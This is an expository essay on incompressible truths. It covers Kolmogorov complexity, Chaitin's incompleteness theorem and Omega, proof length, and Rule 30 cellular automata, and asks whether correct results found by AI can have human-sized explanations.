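# Incompressible truths and computational irreducibility: when correct results have no short explanation

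## What it means for an explanation to be short

An incompressible truth, in the loose sense, is a correct result that has no explanation much shorter than the computation that produced it. Strictly, mathematicians apply the word "incompressible" to strings of symbols. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring the information in a string by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Their idea grew into algorithmic information theory, which defines exactly what it means for something to have no short description. It is harder to say whether a theorem, a chess move or a scientific prediction can lack a short explanation in a similar way, partly because "short" and "explanation" can each mean several things.

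The question matters in practice because artificial intelligence may find correct results that no person would have found. People will often want to know why such a result holds, so that they can use the idea elsewhere or judge whether to act on it. Distillation here means turning the result into a human-sized explanation, one that a trained person can read, follow and use within months at most. (Engineers also use the word for training a small model on a large one's outputs.) Many people hope that somebody, perhaps the machine itself, can always do this, but it is possible only if a human-sized explanation exists.

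### Programs as strings of bits

In 1936 Alan Turing set out to describe what a person does when calculating by rule on paper. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) presents the standard version of his machine, which has a tape divided into cells, a head that scans one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. Each cell holds a 0, a 1 or nothing. At every step, the machine's current state and the symbol under the head pick out one rule, which determines whether the machine writes, erases or moves one cell left or right, and which state comes next. When no rule applies, the machine halts and leaves its output on the tape. For every function that a program in Python, C or LISP can compute, there is a machine of this simple kind that computes it too.

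Because the list of rules is finite, one can write it as a string of bits, and so number all the possible machines. Turing's decisive step was a universal machine, U, which takes the number of any machine together with an input and simulates that machine on that input. U is an idealised general-purpose computer, and a program is simply a string of bits that U reads. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is then

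K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x and halt. (Textbooks distinguish a "plain" version from a "prefix" version, in which every program must mark its own end. The two differ by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the length, which makes no difference to anything here.)

The definition depends on U, and that looks like a defect, since a string might have a short program on one computer and a long one on another. The repair is a short argument. Let V be some other computer, and let q be the shortest program that prints x on V. Since U can simulate any machine, there is a fixed string s that makes U behave like V. Put s in front of q, in a code that lets U detect where s ends, and U prints x. Hence

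K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |s|,

and s depends on V but not on x. Swap the two computers and the same bound holds the other way, so the two measures never differ by more than a constant, however long x may be. In practice s is an interpreter for one programming language written in another. Bédard notes an exception for contrived universal machines, such as one that accepts its programs only in unary notation.

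Kolmogorov expected the constant to be hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, for reasonable choices of computer, a remark Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) quote in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*. The complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would then be well defined in practice. But *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) points out that the theorem sets no upper limit on the constant, and even a few hundred bits is far more than the information in a string of ten digits, so K is not useful for strings that short, let alone for a single digit.

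No program can calculate K(x) for every x. One can run more and more programs in parallel and record the length of the shortest that has printed x so far. This estimate can only fall, but a shorter program may still be running, and no general method can determine whether it will ever stop. In the terminology of *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026), K is computable only from above. An investigator can therefore always report the shortest description known, but needs a separate argument to show that no shorter one exists.

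### The digits of pi and a billion coin flips

Take the first billion decimal digits of pi. Written out compactly they fill about 3.3 billion bits. A code built on the frequencies of the digits saves nothing, because each of the ten digits turns up about equally often. Bédard, who uses ten billion digits for the same purpose, has the sender transmit a formula instead:

π = 4 (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …),

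along with the number of digits wanted. A few lines of code do the job, so K of this enormous string is tiny.

If you toss a fair coin a billion times and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the result also looks like noise, but almost certainly no short program produces it, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Such a string is incompressible, meaning that its shortest program is about as long as the string itself.

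Pi differs from a sequence of coin tosses because a short program generates its digits, but someone who saw only the digits could easily miss this. *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2021) quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who observes that probably all serious mathematicians believe each digit makes up about 10 per cent of pi's expansion in the long run, although nobody has a proof or expects to find one. The belief rests at least partly on the millions of calculated digits, which pass statistical tests for randomness.

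### Four quantities that "short" can refer to

K measures the length of a description and ignores the time needed to compute a result from it. The number of terms needed to get a billion correct digits from the formula above is roughly 1 followed by a billion zeros, so no computer will ever finish adding them. Other formulas, hardly longer to write down, yield about fourteen new digits per term, and with one of those a desktop computer needs minutes. K barely distinguishes the two programs. Leonid Levin's variant, which Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff call much finer, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. On that measure the slow program comes to about 3.3 billion bits, no better than writing the digits out, while the fast one comes to its own length plus about 40 bits. Stephen Wolfram's computational irreducibility concerns running time rather than length. It is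 the claim that for some processes nobody can learn the outcome much faster than by running them step by step. Wiles's *Kolmogorov Complexity vs. Computational Irreducibility* treats the two as different limits on simplification, and the slow and fast programs for pi show why they should be kept separate.

Proof length is a different measure, the number of symbols in a derivation within a formal system. Such a system consists of an exact language, a fixed set of axioms, and rules of inference so precise that a machine can verify any proof. A proof can be far longer than the statement it proves. DeDeo (2024), in *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, gives an example from Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose that the conjecture fails for some number n a thousand digits long. The statement "n is not the sum of two primes" fits on a page. It can always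 be proved by going through every prime p below n and showing that n − p is not prime, but this proof would have more than 10⁹⁹⁵ clauses. Nobody could ever write it down, and DeDeo calls the reason it provides "transparently unsatisfying". The problem is the proof's length, because the same method gives a perfectly good reason in small cases. For example, a teacher who cannot divide 83 pupils into equal groups can see why by going through the possible group sizes one by one.

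The last quantity is the effort a person needs to understand, which has no unit. It varies with the reader's training, and philosophers do not agree on what an explanation in mathematics is. Baker (2009), in *Mathematical Accidents and the End of Explanation*, found nothing like a consensus. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) describes one obstacle. On a standard account, an explanation supplies facts that the person asking did not know. But in standard models of knowledge, everybody knows every mathematical truth, because such truths hold in every situation a person could consider possible, so no mathematical fact could explain anything. The paper proposes a new definition to avoid this problem, but the definition does not provide a measure in bits.

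### Why is this digit a 7?

Suppose the digit at some position in the first billion digits of pi is a 7, and someone asks why. The one-line program "print 7" produces the right answer but explains nothing, so the question is not about the complexity of the answer. The person asking wants a derivation of the digit from the definition of pi that is shorter than the calculation, or that at least gives a reason to expect a 7. Nobody knows of one, and as far as anyone can tell, the digit is a 7 because the calculation comes out that way.

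Baker gives similar examples. The sequence 1828 appears twice in the first ten digits of e, and the fraction 355/113 agrees with pi to six decimal places. Both facts are easy to check, but Baker recognises no explanation for either. He attributes the lack of an explanation for the fraction to the structure of the proof. Calculating pi and dividing 355 by 113 have no steps in common, so nothing in the two calculations accounts for the agreement. On his view, tracing a theorem back to the axioms of arithmetic is in itself no more explanatory than tracing an event back to the Big Bang.

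Gowers thinks that pi almost certainly contains a million sevens in a row, but he is unsure whether this has a feasibly short proof. In a passage reproduced in *Notes in Pure Mathematics & Mathematical Structures in Physics* (2021), he writes that "perhaps there is and perhaps there isn't." The obvious proof would give the position of such a run and calculate the digits there. But if pi's digits behave like random ones, the first such run lies so far out that writing down its position takes about a million digits, and no physical computer could reach it.

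Shortcuts are sometimes found late, so it is hard to be sure that none exists. For a long time, the only known way to compute a distant digit of pi was to compute all the digits before it. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a formula that gives the base-16 digit at any chosen position without computing the earlier ones. Few people had expected such a formula to exist. The work still grows with the position, and the formula doesn't explain why a digit has the value it does.

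### Checking a proof and understanding it

A proof checker, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), is a program that takes a statement and a proof written in a formal language and accepts the proof only if every step follows, by a permitted rule, from the axioms or earlier steps. Checking does not require understanding what the proof is about. As DeDeo explains, the time it takes grows only moderately with the length of the proof, but this does not limit how long the proof can be.

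A person who runs the checker learns that the theorem holds, provided that the formal statement means what its author intended, which a person still has to judge. Someone who understands the proof can also identify its two or three key steps, predict what fails if an assumption is dropped, and adapt the argument to a similar problem. Mathematicians therefore value explanatory proofs, which show why a theorem is true, above proofs that show only that it is true. A machine-checked proof may be of either kind, and the checker gives the same result for both.

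### Five points of comparison

To compare a random string with a chess table or a theorem, we need the same five facts about each. The 7 in pi is an example for which all five have a value.

- The length of the question. "Why is the digit at position n a 7?" takes one line, and n itself at most nine digits.
- The cost of finding the answer, here some minutes of computing.
- The cost of checking it. For pi this mostly means calculating again by another formula. Elsewhere the search leaves behind a certificate, data that let a checker confirm the answer without repeating the search: the prime factors of a large number may take years to find, and a single multiplication confirms them.
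- The shortest explanation known, which for the 7 is the program together with its run.
- The standing of the claim that nothing shorter exists. It may be proved, it may be conjectured, or it may be only apparent, meaning that people have looked and found nothing. For the 7 it is only apparent.

The last entry is the easiest to overstate. Baker concedes that calling a result an "accident" is rarely definitive, because one can seldom rule out a later unified proof. A similar difficulty arises in proof complexity, the study of how long proofs must be. DeDeo draws on results that assume NP ≠ coNP, a widely believed but unproven hypothesis which amounts to saying that no proof system has a reasonably short proof for every tautology (a formula that is true whatever the truth of its parts). Under that assumption, for some fixed ε above zero, at least 2^(εn) tautologies of length n have only very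 long proofs. Adding axioms does not give all of these tautologies short proofs, unless one adds an axiom of similar length for each. Other results suggest that no efficient method exists for showing that a given tautology is one of the hard ones. So one can have good grounds for thinking that many truths lack short proofs and still be unable to identify one.

Mathematicians nevertheless keep finding readable proofs of the things they care about. DeDeo considers the possible explanation that they have, in effect, changed the objects they study until the interesting facts about them have efficient proofs. If so, the success of human mathematics is weak evidence about what a machine will find when it studies other objects. DeDeo imagines automated provers establishing "alien lemmas", statements that people would know to be true and could build on, but whose proofs offer no insight and lack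 the internal structure needed to compress them. He is wary of this idea because the hard tautologies that are easy to write down tend to be arbitrary claims of no evident use, and nobody has shown that many useful truths are of this kind.

When a machine produces an important, correct result and no person can follow the reason for it, there may be an explanation short enough for people to understand that nobody has found yet, or there may be none. More work on distillation is useful only if such an explanation exists, and when the result first appears, it may be impossible to tell whether one does.

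## Random strings and Chaitin's number Omega

Twenty coin tosses, written as 1s and 0s, have 2²⁰ possible results, a little more than a million, all equally likely. In *Scientific American*, Chaitin (1975) used this example to show that a series cannot count as random merely because a coin produced it, since a coin can also produce an obvious pattern. For long strings, K is a better criterion. Mathematicians can prove that nearly all long strings lack a short program, but they can almost never prove this about a particular long string, and logicians have argued for decades over what that means.

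### Most strings have no short program

The proof is a matter of counting. A program is a string of bits, so there are at most 2 programs of one bit, 4 of two bits, and so on. Counting the empty string as well, at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−21) = 2^(n−20) − 1

programs are shorter than n − 20 bits, and each of them prints at most one string. But there are 2^n strings of n bits. The share of them that some program can shorten by more than 20 bits is therefore less than 2^(n−20) / 2^n = 2^(−20), or fewer than one in a million.

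The length n cancels out, so the odds are the same for a thousand bits as for a billion. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) starts from the general rule that at most a fraction 2^(−c) of the n-bit strings have complexity below n − c. If you toss a coin a billion times, the chance that some program more than 100 bits shorter than the resulting string can produce it is less than one in 10³⁰. There are 2^n strings of n bits but only 2^n − 1 programs shorter than n bits, so at every length at least one string has no program shorter than itself.

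### Why no program can compute K

The counting argument doesn't show which strings are incompressible. To find out, we would want a program that calculates K(x) for any x. Suppose such a program existed and was 100,000 bits long. We could add a loop that goes through all strings in order of length, calculates K for each, and stops after printing the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits. By the counting argument, there is such a string. The loop needs perhaps another thousand bits, so a program of 101,000 bits prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a longer program for K if we replace the million with a larger number, which takes only a few more bits to write down.

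This is a precise version of Berry's paradox. The phrase "the first natural number which cannot be named in less than a billion words" names that number in 14 words. English leaves unclear what counts as naming a number, but K defines it exactly, so the paradox becomes a proof that the program does not exist.

Computing K would also solve the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program eventually stops, which Turing proved no program can do in general. Bienvenu and colleagues give the argument. Given a table of the exact complexity of every string of up to N bits, we can run all programs in parallel until each string has been produced by a program of the listed length. Let B(N) be the number of steps this takes. Any program p that eventually halts, and is shorter than N bits by a margin of a few times log N, must halt within B(N) steps. If p ran longer, we could run it,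 count its steps, run the other programs for the same time, read off the complete table, and print an N-bit string of complexity at least N. But this procedure needs only p, the number N and some fixed instructions, which total fewer than N bits, so the string's complexity would be below N, a contradiction. Anyone with the table can therefore wait B(N) steps and know that every program of p's length or less that is still running will run forever.

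### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

Mathematicians often prove things about particular objects that no general method would have found, but proof also has limits. Kurt Gödel showed in 1930 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and with axioms that a program can list, leaves some true statements unproved. In the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin found that some of these statements are about complexity. For every such system there is a constant c such that the system cannot prove "K(x) > c" for any particular string x.

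1. Let F be the formal system. A machine can check any proof in F, so a program can go through all possible sequences of symbols in order of length and discard those that are not valid proofs. Have it look for a proof that ends in "K(x) > 101,000" for some specific string x, print that x, and halt.
2. Suppose that the axioms of F, the proof checker and the search loop together take 100,000 bits. Writing the number 101,000 into the program takes fewer than 40 more.
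3. If F proves any statement of this form, the search will find the first such proof and print its x. A program of at most 100,040 bits then prints x, so K(x) ≤ 100,040.
4. The run that printed x was a finite computation, and F is strong enough to reproduce any finite computation step by step. So F also proves K(x) ≤ 100,040, and with it a contradiction. If F is consistent, it has no proof of the form described, and the search goes on for ever.

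Fewer than 2^101,001 strings have a complexity of 101,000 or less. The infinitely many others have a higher complexity, but F cannot prove this for any particular string. A string produced by 102,000 coin tosses has a complexity above 101,000, except with a probability of less than one in 10³⁰⁰. So whenever we like, we can produce a statement that F cannot prove and be practically certain that it is true.

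Bienvenu and colleagues asked whether that is useful. They added such statements to Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Someone tosses a coin n times and adopts as a new axiom that the resulting string has complexity at least n − 1000, accepting a risk of less than 2^(−1000) that the axiom is false. The enlarged system proves the new axiom, which Peano arithmetic cannot. But if a theorem is fixed before the tosses, and the chance of proving it this way is greater than the accepted risk, then Peano arithmetic proves it without any new axiom. This is because Peano arithmetic proves that at most a fraction 2^(−1000) of the candidate axioms are false. If more than that fraction imply the theorem, at least one of the candidates that imply it must be true, so the theorem is true.

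The random axioms can still make proofs much shorter, unless the problem classes NP and PSPACE are the same, which most computer scientists believe they are not. Let r be the first n-bit string, in dictionary order, with complexity at least n. Adding the single axiom K(r) ≥ n lets Peano arithmetic prove every true statement of the form "no number is a counterexample" (the form of Goldbach's conjecture), up to a complexity slightly below n. But nobody has a procedure for finding r, and for most incompressible strings of the same length the corresponding axiom is much weaker.

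### The halting probability

Chaitin's second incompleteness result concerns a number instead of a collection of strings. Omega is the sum

Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all programs p that halt,

so that a halting program of three bits contributes 1/8 and one of ten bits contributes 1/1024. The definition requires the version of K in which every program marks its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. If the only halting programs were 1, 00 and 010, Omega would be 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. Without the rule the sum can exceed 1, as it does for 0, 1 and 00, and over all programs it would be infinite. Chaitin has said that it took him ten years to get this right.

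Omega, often called the halting probability, is the probability that the universal computer U eventually halts when each bit it reads is decided by a coin toss. Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, objects to describing it as the probability of drawing a halting program from a bag of all programs, as Chaitin himself has done. Salehi proves that if equally long strings have equal chances of being drawn, the probability of drawing a halting program is always smaller than Omega.

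Knowing the first n bits of Omega after the binary point would be enough to determine whether any program of up to n bits halts. Those bits form a number, Ωₙ, that is below Omega by less than 2^(−n). If all programs run in parallel, and each program of length k adds 2^(−k) to a running total when it halts, the total approaches Omega from below and at some moment passes Ωₙ. If a program of up to n bits halted after that moment, it would add at least 2^(−n) and take the total above Omega, which is impossible. So any program of up to n bits that is still running at that moment will never halt.

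A short program can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and halt if it finds one, so a few thousand bits of Omega would be enough, in principle, to decide the conjecture. In practice this would take far too long, because the time until the total passes Ωₙ grows faster with n than any computable function.

It also follows that Omega's bits are incompressible. With the first n of them, we could find every program of up to n bits that halts, list all the strings these programs print, and then print the first string not on the list. That string has complexity above n, and we computed it from only the first n bits of Omega and a fixed set of instructions. So the first n bits of Omega must have complexity at least n, less a constant. Omega has a one-line definition, but no program can print its digits one after another, as a short program can for pi.

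A sound formal system F can determine only finitely many bits of Omega, because otherwise a program could use F's theorems to compress Omega's initial bits too far. Suppose that F proved the values of a million bits scattered among the first ten million. A program could list the theorems of F until it had collected those million bits, and take the other nine million from a list written out in full. If F and the instructions take 100,000 bits, the program would print the first ten million bits of Omega from about 9.1 million, far fewer than any reasonable computer needs. Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, prove the general statement that for any sound formal system with enough arithmetic one can calculate a number N such that the system determines at most N bits of Omega, wherever they are.

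Chaitin expressed the bits of Omega in ordinary arithmetic, using an equation with about 17,000 variables and one parameter, n. The equation, which fills some 200 pages, has infinitely many whole-number solutions if the nth bit of Omega is 1 and finitely many if it is 0. Any given formal system can determine which case holds for only finitely many values of n.

The number of bits that a system can determine also depends heavily on the choice of U. Robert Solovay constructed a universal computer for which ZFC, the axioms of set theory that most mathematicians use, cannot determine a single bit of Omega, provided that ZFC proves no false statements about whole numbers. Calude (2002), in *Chaitin Ω numbers, Solovay machines, and Gödel incompleteness*, extended this by showing that the Omega of any universal computer is also the Omega of another one for which ZFC can determine only the 1s before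 the first 0. By contrast, Raatikainen (2000), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Undecidability*, numbered the machines so that a theory of minimal complexity can determine a very long run of Omega's digits, which begins 0.4999 in decimal notation.

### True for no reason?

Chaitin holds that Omega shows some mathematical facts are true for no reason. Raatikainen quotes a 1989 lecture that describes mathematical truth in this area as "a perfect coin toss", which he thinks is overstated. A program can print a guess for each bit of Omega and revise it as more programs halt. It will revise each guess only a finite number of times, and the final guess will be correct, although nobody can tell when a guess is final. So a deterministic procedure generates Omega, and Raatikainen doubts that a theory which counts such a sequence as random has captured randomness.

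The objection is stronger against the word "random" than against the claim that the bits are incompressible, which doesn't depend on where they come from. The two sides also partly talk past each other about reasons. Each bit of Omega is determined by which programs halt, but Chaitin proved that no theory can yield n of the bits unless its axioms contain about n bits of information, so in the long run one can do little better than assume the bits one wants. Whether such a fact has no reason, or has one as long as the fact itself, depends on what one counts as a reason.

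Raatikainen also denies that Omega is an extreme case of unprovability. Peano arithmetic, extended with every true statement of the form "no number is a counterexample", determines all of Omega's bits. The extended theory still cannot prove the Paris–Harrington theorem, a fairly simple statement about colouring finite sets. Some of the hardest truths to prove are therefore short, natural statements that do not look random.

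### Does a theory's size limit what it can prove?

Chaitin also drew a conclusion about theories as a whole. His *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (1974) treats the axioms of a formal system as a program that lists its theorems, so a theory has a complexity just as a string does. In the proof above, the constant c is slightly larger than the size of F. Chaitin took this to mean that a theory's information content limits its strength, and said that one cannot derive "a twenty-pound theorem" from "ten pounds of axioms". If he were right, incompleteness would have a simple cause, and we could tell from a theorem's complexity that some theories are too small to prove it.

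Van Lambalgen, the best-known early critic, argued in *Algorithmic information theory* (1989) that the complexity of the axioms is not a good measure of information. Infinitely many theories between Peano arithmetic and set theory, each stronger than the last, have the same constant c. In 1996 the philosopher Don Fallis pointed out that the claim about weight is false if taken literally. Only finitely many sentences are less complex than a given theory, and every theory has infinitely many theorems, so nearly all of its theorems are more complex than the theory. For example, Peano arithmetic proves 1 + n = n + 1 for every number n, including numbers with a billion random digits. Chaitin had already conceded this in 1992. He restated the principle to cover only theorems which assert that a specific object is complex. Salehi notes that this restated principle is the same as the incompleteness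 theorem.

Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, traces the mistake to the difference between using a word and mentioning it, as when we use "Boston" to talk about a city of some 800,000 inhabitants but mention it to say that the word has six letters. Chaitin's metaphor compares the complexity of the axioms as written with the complexity that a theorem ascribes to something else. Raatikainen adds that longer sets of axioms are often weaker. A huge, irregular list of equations such as 7 = 7 is very complex and almost useless, while the single axiom "everything equals itself" implies the whole list.

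Raatikainen's main argument concerns the constant. He shows that the smallest value of c that works depends on the first machine in the numbering that never halts but that F cannot prove never halts. Chaitin's proof gives only a value that is large enough, which readers took to be the smallest. By rearranging the numbering, Raatikainen can make the constant zero for every sound theory from the weakest arithmetic to ZFC, or enormous for a theory with very simple axioms. These constructions are less damaging than they look, because they measure complexity by a machine's position in a list instead of by program length in bits, and a defender of Chaitin could dismiss the lists as contrived. Raatikainen's next example also works when complexity is measured in bits. It compares second-order arithmetic, which is strong enough for all ordinary mathematics, with Robinson arithmetic, a very weak theory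 with only seven axioms about numbers. If the strongest statement of the form K(w) > c that second-order arithmetic proves is added to Robinson arithmetic as an eighth axiom, the two theories have the same constant, although the weak one still proves hardly any mathematics.

Part of Chaitin's idea holds. Each theory has a limit on the complexity it can establish for any particular string, and this limit is at most the theory's size plus a constant. Salehi notes that a theory which proves everything another does never has a lower limit. But the limit is a whole number, so it cannot be different for each of the infinitely many theories of different strength that lie between two given ones.

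In 2005 Calude and Jürgensen tried to save the general principle by changing the measure. They subtracted a sentence's length from its complexity, writing δ(x) = K(x) − |x|, which stays small for 1 + n = n + 1 however large n becomes. They claimed that every theory of the usual kind has a bound N such that no theorem has a δ above N, and concluded that the probability that a true sentence of length n is provable tends to zero as n grows, while the probability that a sentence is true does not. If this were correct, it would be the best reason so far to believe that most truths are unprovable, not only those about the complexity of strings.

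Salehi refutes the claim with the sentence "if a contradiction holds, then S", where S can be any sentence, however complex. Every theory proves this sentence, because anything follows from a contradiction. It is only a few fixed symbols longer than S, so its δ is almost the same. If some S had a δ well above N, the theory would therefore prove a sentence whose δ was also above N, contrary to the claim. The original proof gets its bound from rules of grammar that unprovable sentences also obey, so the bound cannot separate them from the theorems.

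Salehi finds ways to weigh theories under which Chaitin's principle is true. One is to number all sentences and add 2^(−n) to a theory's weight for each sentence n that it proves. But this weight only restates what the theory proves. Salehi also shows that no program can compute a weight that satisfies the principle and gives theories of different strength different weights, unless a program can decide every question in the underlying logic.

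The most recent attempt to defend Chaitin draws on the results of Bienvenu and colleagues, who showed that a higher bound does give a stronger theory when the axioms about complexity are well chosen. Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, calls this more promising than earlier strategies but concludes that it also fails. He proposes instead to read the theorem as a trade-off, in which we lose the ability to certify randomness if we define it strongly enough. Checking that a string contains about as many 1s as 0s takes only counting, and the binary digits of pi pass that test as far as anyone has checked. Incompressibility is a stricter standard, which pi fails, but nobody can prove that a particular long string meets it. This is a much weaker claim about the causes of incompleteness than Chaitin's, and it fits the proofs better.

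### Questions that nobody asks

Two kinds of question matter for the comparison with other cases: why a particular coin-toss string x has the bits it has, and why the nth bit of Omega is what it is.

| | A string x of n coin tosses | The nth bit of Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the question | n bits, because the question has to contain x | A short definition and the number n |
| Cost of finding the answer | n tosses | No program can do it for every n |
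| Cost of checking it | A glance at the record of the tosses; no proof that x is incompressible, once n is large | A proof, for the finitely many bits that a given system determines |
| Shortest explanation known | x itself | For the other bits, none short of a new axiom |
| Standing of the claim that nothing shorter exists | Proved for nearly all strings, unprovable for any particular long one | Proved for the first n bits taken together, up to a constant |

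The coin-toss string has no short explanation, but someone who asks why the coin produced this sequence will accept that a person tossed it, without needing an explanation of each toss. People also rarely want explanations for statements of the form K(x) > c. Mathematicians had no interest in such statements before Chaitin, and Bienvenu and colleagues showed that even a large supply of true ones, picked at random, would not help to prove a theorem chosen in advance.

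The counting argument therefore does not imply that most interesting truths lack explanations. It applies to strings drawn at random from all strings of a given length, and nobody chooses theorems, scientific questions or chess positions that way. Extending the conclusion from strings to truths would require something like the claim of Calude and Jürgensen, and even a correct version of that claim would cover all sentences of length n, nearly all of which no person would ever write down.

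People mostly ask short questions. If a program can work out the answer to one, the question and the program together are a short description of that answer, however long the program runs. Such an answer is never incompressible in Chaitin's sense, even when it is a billion digits long. If it has no explanation that a person could follow, the reason must be the length of the computation.

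## Rule 30 and other cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that change colour in step, all following the same fixed rule. The rule usually fits on one line, so any pattern it makes has a low K, however intricate it looks. The computation may still be long. As Wolfram recalls in *Can AI Solve Science?*, he assumed in 1981 that simple rules would produce simple behaviour, and he came across Rule 30 only because he had a computer run every rule of the simplest type.

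In these elementary automata the cells form an endless row, and each is black (1) or white (0). A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colour combinations, and a rule assigns a next colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbers each rule by reading its eight results as a binary number, from the result for 111 down to the result for 000. Rule 30's results are 00011110, which is 30 in binary, and Rule 90's are 01011010.

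### Two rules, one black cell

Under Rule 90 a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. Under Rule 30 a cell takes the colour of its left neighbour if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both white, and the opposite colour otherwise. When each rule starts from a single black cell in a white row, Rule 90 produces nested triangles. Rule 30 produces one large triangle with some regular stripes on its left side and apparent noise elsewhere.

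Rule 90 has a shortcut. A black cell passes its colour to both neighbours, and two arrivals at the same cell cancel, so a cell is black after t steps if an odd number of routes lead to it from the starting cell. There are C(t,k) routes with k moves to the right and t − k to the left, one for each way to choose which k of the t moves go right. These routes all end at the same cell, so that cell is black exactly when C(t,k) is odd.

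For t = 1000 these numbers have up to 300 digits, but nobody has to calculate them. C(t,k) is the coefficient of x^k in (1 + x)^t. If only odd and even matter, (1 + x)² = 1 + 2x + x² is the same as 1 + x², squaring again gives 1 + x⁴, and so on. Since 1000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8,

(1 + x)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≡ (1 + x⁵¹²)(1 + x²⁵⁶)(1 + x¹²⁸)(1 + x⁶⁴)(1 + x³²)(1 + x⁸),

where ≡ means "equal apart from even coefficients". The power x^k appears on the right only if k is a sum of some of those six numbers. For k = 8 it is, so the cell 984 places to the left of the centre is black after 1000 steps. But 500 = 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 16 + 4, and 16 and 4 are not available, so the cell for k = 500, which is the centre, is white.

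Put more simply, the cell is black when k and t − k have no binary 1 in the same position. At step 1000, the cell with k = 8 is black because 8 and 992 (1000 and 1111100000 in binary) share no 1s, and the cell with k = 500 is white because both numbers are 500. Running the rule for 1000 steps means working out about a million cells, whereas the test compares ten pairs of digits. At the centre k always equals t − k, so the centre column of Rule 90 is white at every step after the start.

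The centre column of Rule 30 begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, and nobody has found a comparable test for it. If p, q and r are the colours of the left neighbour, the cell and the right neighbour, then Rule 90 is p + r and Rule 30 is p + q + r + qr, where only whether the sum is odd or even matters. Counting routes works when contributions add up, and in Rule 30 the product qr prevents this. Without that product the rule would be Rule 150, which has a complete algebraic theory. In Rule 150, the nth cell of the column next to the centre depends only on whether n written in binary ends in an even or an odd number of zeros.

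### Wolfram's three prize questions

Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered 30,000 dollars for answers to three questions about the centre column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white cells occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes at least about n computational steps. Papers from September 2026 still treat all three as open.

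The first billion cells show no repetition, but a pattern can change its behaviour late. Wolfram gives the example of a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then keeps one colour for at least a million. The best partial result on repetition is Erica Jen's 1986 proof that no two columns of Rule 30 can both become periodic. For neighbouring columns, the proof can use the fact that a cell's new colour, its old colour and its right neighbour's old colour together determine its left neighbour's old colour. Two neighbouring columns therefore determine the whole pattern to their left. If both repeated every p steps from step T onward, every column further left would do so too. Any of those columns that is d cells left of the centre, with d larger than T + p, is white until step d, because the pattern grows by one cell per step on each side. That covers a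 full period after step T, so the column would have to stay white for ever. But the leftmost cell of the pattern is always black, and it reaches the column at step d.

The argument needs two columns, and nobody knows how to make it work with one. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, settled the simplest case for a single column by proving that no column ever settles on one colour if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of black cells. For any given right half of the starting row, only one left half keeps the centre white for ever, and that left half contains infinitely many black cells unless the whole row is white. The case of a column that settles on black already followed from Jen's work. Rule 90 behaves differently, since two black cells with one white cell between them keep the middle column white for ever. Condrey's proof doesn't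 cover columns that repeat every two or more steps, and the paper shows that the method doesn't extend to them in any simple way.

The first billion cells contain 500,025,038 black and 499,974,962 white ones. A fair coin tossed a billion times would produce an imbalance at least that large about once in nine tries. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that if coin tosses decide the colours of the whole starting row, every later cell is black with probability one half. This is because changing the left neighbour's colour under Rule 30 always changes the new cell's colour, whatever the other two cells are. But the result is an average over all starting rows, and the prize question concerns one row.

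Computing the nth cell of Rule 30's centre column directly takes on the order of n² cell updates. Wolfram doesn't doubt that one can do somewhat better than n², but he strongly suspects that nobody can do better than n. He has tried neural networks and many statistical tests without finding any regularity to exploit. Rule 150 has a shortcut that reads the binary digits of n one at a time and needs hardly any memory. Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, rules out the simplest versions of this shortcut for Rule 30. Using the first 131,072 cells, Nersissian showed that any device that produces the centre column by reading the digits of n from the lowest upward must have at least 8,191 internal states. This doesn't rule out a larger device.

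| | Rule 90, any cell at step t | Rule 30, centre cell at step t |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the question | The rule, t and k | The rule and t |
| Cost of finding the answer | One comparison for each binary digit of t | On the order of t² cell updates by the direct method |
| Cost of checking it | The same comparison | In practice, running the rule again |
| Shortest explanation known | The binary test and its derivation | The rule together with its run |
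| Standing of the claim that nothing shorter exists | Does not arise | Conjectured |

The prize question about work concerns a stronger claim than that Rule 30's cells lack human-sized explanations. A method that computed the nth cell in n steps instead of n² would be a remarkable discovery, but it would still take a billion steps to reach the billionth cell. Explaining that cell to a person would require something close to the Rule 90 test. It is therefore easier to believe that the cells lack human-sized explanations than that the rule is irreducible in Wolfram's sense.

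### From Rule 30 to a general principle

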